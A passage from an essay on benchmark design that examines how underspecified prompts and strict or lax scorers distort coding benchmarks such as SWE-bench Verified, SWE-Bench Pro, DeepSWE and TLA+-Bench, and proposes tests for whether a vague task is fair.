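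*Good Benchmarks* objects to vague prompts combined with strict scorers. It concedes that people rarely write complete requirements, and it even prefers short prompts. But when a prompt allows several reasonable approaches, it says, either the scorer must accept all of them or the author must tighten the prompt, which is usually simpler.

### The case for vague prompts

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, presents a coding benchmark in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). In Cognition's experience, models struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints, and most coding benchmarks miss this. If that is right, a benchmark with only complete prompts will overestimate how much work people can hand to an agent.

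Models' scores are more spread out on the new version. Six models scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on version 1.1, and between 23.9% and 45.5% on version 2.0. But Cognition also made the scoring stricter and the tasks larger, with 89% more lines of code in the average reference solution, so we can't tell from these scores whether unstated constraints contributed to the wider spread.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* is designed to keep prompts realistic without a strict scorer. Its prompts read like messages to a colleague, while the SWE-Bench Pro prompt it uses for contrast runs to 6,008 characters and names about 39 pieces of code. An agent follows recipes from experts to write tests that suit each submitted solution. The tests can penalize a solution for ignoring an important practice in the existing code, even if the prompt doesn't mention it. That seems fair if a good engineer would notice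 the practice by reading the code. But two models may face tests of different strictness. Snorkel AI could measure this by submitting several correct solutions written in different ways, along with some faulty ones.

Another approach is to leave a lot out of the prompt but give the agent a reliable way to find it. In each of the 50 tasks in Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, an agent gets a program that it can run but not read, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The documentation covers only part of this behaviour, so the agent has to work out the rest by running the original. On the earlier ProgramBench, four frontier agents spent 23–34% of their actions doing so.

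### What reviewers found in SWE-bench

SWE-bench takes problem reports from open-source software projects and scores a repair with the tests that came with the project's own fix. People wrote the reports for colleagues who could discuss them, so the reports and the tests don't always match.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an early review in which 93 developers examined 1,699 tasks, three to a task. For 38.3% of tasks, at least one of the three considered the problem description seriously underspecified, and for 61.1%, at least one considered the tests unfair to valid solutions. Because one developer's flag was enough to count a task, the average developer flagged between 13% and 38% of the descriptions, depending on how much the three agreed.

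In one task, a user asks why a software library ignores an option called "copy". To pass, a solution must issue a warning with the exact wording the project's developers later agreed on in a discussion the solver can't see.

OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and built a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, from 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2%. Scores also rose within groups of tasks with similar estimated repair times, so the increase didn't come only from a larger share of easy tasks. The two scores imply that GPT-4o had been solving roughly 8% of the discarded tasks, so not all of them were impossible, but many would have looked like some of the hardest in the benchmark.

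The review didn't catch everything. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 of the 500 tasks, which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on a particular implementation. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions.
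- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description left out. One description covers a single bug, while its tests cover three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks. A model that solved every task except these would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI had selected tasks that a strong model often failed, and many of them turned out to be faulty. A grade based on measured difficulty would likewise rate many faulty tasks as hard.

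Hidden requirements can also favour a model that saw the fix during training over an equally capable model that didn't. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. Such tasks may separate models quite well, but the differences in score partly reflect what each model has memorised.

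OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents examined the flagged tasks with access to the code, which helped them tell true underspecification from gaps that nearby code could fill. A researcher then made the final judgement, labelling 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

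A model can still pass a "broken" task. Some of these tasks had tests that checked too little, which makes a task easier to pass. The best model scored 80.3% on the benchmark, so if 27.4% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark. The agent review flagged only 4.1% for weak tests. The model therefore passed some tasks flagged for other faults, perhaps because it guessed well or remembered the fix, or because the reviewers were too strict.

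In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements its tests assume, and a second score on any cleaner subset. On a graded benchmark, the second score would be most useful if reported for each grade. If removing the faulty tasks made the hard grade about as easy as the medium one, much of the hard grade's difficulty probably came from the faults.

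### Requirements that no test checks

The tests can also check for less than the prompt requires. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents examine 4,487 attempts that had passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks. The agents wrote extra tests based on each prompt and kept only those that the reference solution passed. Of the 4,487 attempts, 34.4% turned out to violate a task requirement.

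Yao and colleagues had to decide when to blame the model and when to blame the prompt. They say that a model skips a requirement if most of its passing attempts fail the extra test for it. Their rule is:

- If the prompt states the requirement, any attempt that violates it fails.
- If the prompt doesn't state it but no more than half of the models skip it, a violation still counts as a failure, because models can evidently infer the requirement.
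- If the prompt doesn't state it and more than half of the models skip it, the requirement is ambiguous, and the fault lies with the prompt.

A prompt counts as underspecified if it has even one ambiguous requirement. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE are underspecified, even though its designers wrote every task from scratch. Three of 13 tasks from SkillsBench and both tasks audited from SWE-Marathon are also underspecified.

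In one DeepSWE task, a monitoring tool has to report that a service has recovered after a set number of successful checks in a row. The prompt doesn't specify whether the report should give the current count from before or after the counter resets, an ambiguity that one more sentence would remove. When the required number is two, the reference solution gives 0, while all seven attempts gave 2.

These ambiguities did not lower the official DeepSWE scores, because the official tests don't check them. The result therefore doesn't show that models fail 29 tasks unfairly, but adding the extra tests to the scorer would cause unfair failures. Yao and colleagues also tried a reduced audit that reuses the tests from a few attempts on all the others. On DeepSWE it rejected 1,822 passing attempts, only about half of which the full audit had rejected. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly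 to underspecified prompts. The full audit lowers the DeepSWE success rate from 45.7% to 25.8%, while the reduced one would lower it to about 16%.

The audit also excludes tasks whose official tests check for more than the prompt specifies. OpenAI often found this fault, so the two counts of underspecified prompts are not comparable.

Using models to decide what a reader can infer has some drawbacks. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a model may recognize a requirement and skip it anyway, for example because its instructions call for minimal changes. Models may also share a misreading, as they often did in the experiments that deleted details from short coding prompts. In a graded benchmark, a requirement that is merely hard to infer could also be classed as ambiguous. Suppose only the two best of six models infer a requirement that any good engineer would expect. This requirement separates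 strong models from weak ones very well, but it would count as ambiguous under the rule. Two years later, most models might infer it, and the same prompt would count as well specified. Human experts would be a more stable standard.

### One score for several kinds of failure

Even when a vague task is fair, a low score doesn't show what went wrong. Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, point out that a model may have misunderstood the request, lacked some knowledge, or made errors that built up over several constraints. Current scores for following complex instructions do little to distinguish these causes.

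In one of Zhou and Shbita's examples, models turn a written description into a diagram of messages between parts of a system, and two other models judge the diagrams on criteria such as syntax, logic and completeness. Adjusting the prompt raised the logic score from 67.7 to 80.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 58.9 to 73.9 for Granite 3.3 8B, but the improvement was not visible in the combined score, which fell. Since all criteria have equal weight, the others must have lost more than 12.9 points in total for Llama and more than 15 for Granite.

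The same thing can happen with the rod task if the duration is missing. One agent might assume ten minutes and correctly calculate 9 °C, while another assumes 300 seconds but makes a numerical error and reports 50 °C. Both fail, but the first handled the physics correctly. A scorer could distinguish the two failures by recording the assumed duration and checking whether the temperature is right for it.

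### Are the descriptions to blame?

Benchmark authors can also check whether their own prompts cause the failures. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models turn a plain description into a specification in TLA+, a language for describing systems in which many things happen at once. A program called a model checker examines every state the system can reach and checks whether the system has the required properties. The best of six models succeeded on 16% of 100 tasks. Bisharat and colleagues give three arguments that the descriptions are not the main problem.

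They note that at least one model solved 19 of the tasks, so a workable description exists. This is good evidence about those 19, but not about the other 81. They add that for every task at least one model wrote valid TLA+, but a model could do that from a useless description.

Bisharat and colleagues also argue that the three frontier models understood the descriptions, because 64% of their failures were well-formed specifications with the wrong names. The model checker's configuration file expects particular names, but the descriptions may not give them. In the paper's own example, a 12-hour clock, the file expects the main formula to be called HC. The published description doesn't mention that name, and the model called its formula Spec. The model also added a constant that the file doesn't define, which would have made the specification fail even with the right name.

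They also ran the models again with the names supplied. The frontier models then succeeded in 56 of 300 attempts (18.7%), up from 30 (10.0%). Since 174 of the original attempts had failed because of names, most of these tasks must have been hard for other reasons too. This experiment supports their conclusion much better than the argument about understanding does. *Good Benchmarks* recommends the same check, and the tasks did not become very easy.

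Finally, they observe that different models solved different tasks from the same descriptions, so the description alone cannot have determined the result. But a missing detail can still make success partly a matter of luck, and with one attempt per task, luck alone would lead models to solve different tasks. All three frontier models also failed in the same way on 30 tasks, and on 29 of these the problem was the names.

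People with TLA+ expertise compared the descriptions with the reference solutions and judged 83% of those used in the tests fully faithful. A description can be faithful and still leave out a name the scorer requires, as the clock example shows. A more convincing audit would have experts write specifications from the descriptions alone and run them through the same model checker.

### How specific real requests are

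Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai from April and May 2026. A language model rated how specific each user's prompts were, from 1 (vague goals with minimal detail) to 6 (precise language with explicit criteria for success). The most common rating was 2, a general direction that lacks precision. The mean was 2.74, and even at level 3 key constraints are missing. Prompts were about 21% more specific for high-stakes tasks than for tasks with no lasting consequences.

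Vagueness also causes trouble in practice. About half of the conversations (49.7%) contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer. Users' underspecification was the source in 18.8% of these and combined with a misinterpretation by the model in another 42.0%, so it played a part in friction in about 30% of all conversations. Users often repaired the problem by correcting the model or supplying more information. A benchmark that gives the agent a vague prompt and no further contact leaves out these repairs.

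The ratings are only approximate. Shao and colleagues refined the instructions for each rating until the model's ratings agreed with people's on a sample of ten conversations, but they don't report its accuracy on a fresh sample. The data also exclude Claude Code and Claude Cowork, so they don't show how people write requests for coding agents. A low rating doesn't mean the request lacks something essential, since someone who asks for dinner ideas may be happy with many different answers.

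No benchmark is known to match this distribution. Zhou and Shbita judged that three of six well-known instruction-following benchmarks use natural instructions, but an instruction can sound natural and still be very specific. Designers could measure how closely a benchmark matches the distribution, because Shao and colleagues publish the wording of all six levels. A benchmark meant to predict chat users' satisfaction should probably come close to the real distribution. One meant to compare models on difficult engineering problems has less reason to match it, and doing so would not make a strict scorer fair.

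### A working test for a vague task

Three questions help to decide whether a vague task is fair.

One test of whether a vague task is hard or faulty is whether a competent person can reach the scored answer from the prompt and the available materials. The best way to find out is to have people who haven't seen the reference solution try the task with the same files and tools. If that is too expensive, *Good Benchmarks* suggests the task's author should at least be able to write out every step from the prompt to the answer. A model's success is weaker evidence because the model may have memorized the answer, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`.

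A designer can check whether the scorer accepts other reasonable readings of a task by submitting correct solutions based on those readings. The designer can also submit nonsense to check whether the scorer is too lenient. Zhou and Shbita found that a program that always answers "AAA" scores 17.55 on IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, close to the 19.72 scored by the early language model GPT-2.

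Can the agent ask for a missing detail and continue once it has the answer?

If the prompt and materials leave only one reasonable answer, a strict scorer is fair. If they leave several, the scorer must accept them all or the agent must be able to ask. Applied to some of the examples, this gives:

| Task | Can a competent person reach the scored answer? | Do other reasonable readings pass? | Can the agent ask? | Result |
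| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copper rod without its diffusivity | Yes, with a handbook | Only with a wide enough tolerance | No | Fair if the tolerance covers the published values |
| Rod without the duration | Only by luck | No | No | Faulty |
| Rod without the duration, user available | Yes, by asking | No | Yes | Fair |
| Rebuilding a program that the agent can run | Yes, by running it | Any code that behaves the same passes | No | Fair |
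| Repair that needs the name `get_annotation` | Only by luck | No | No | Faulty |
| Recovery counter, official tests only | Yes | Yes | No | Fair |

People may still disagree about what a competent person should know. If a prompt omits the diffusivity of copper, a physicist may find it obvious where to look it up, while a reviewer from another field calls the prompt incomplete. In such disputes, *Good Benchmarks* sensibly requires an author who says a detail is standard to cite an authoritative source for it.
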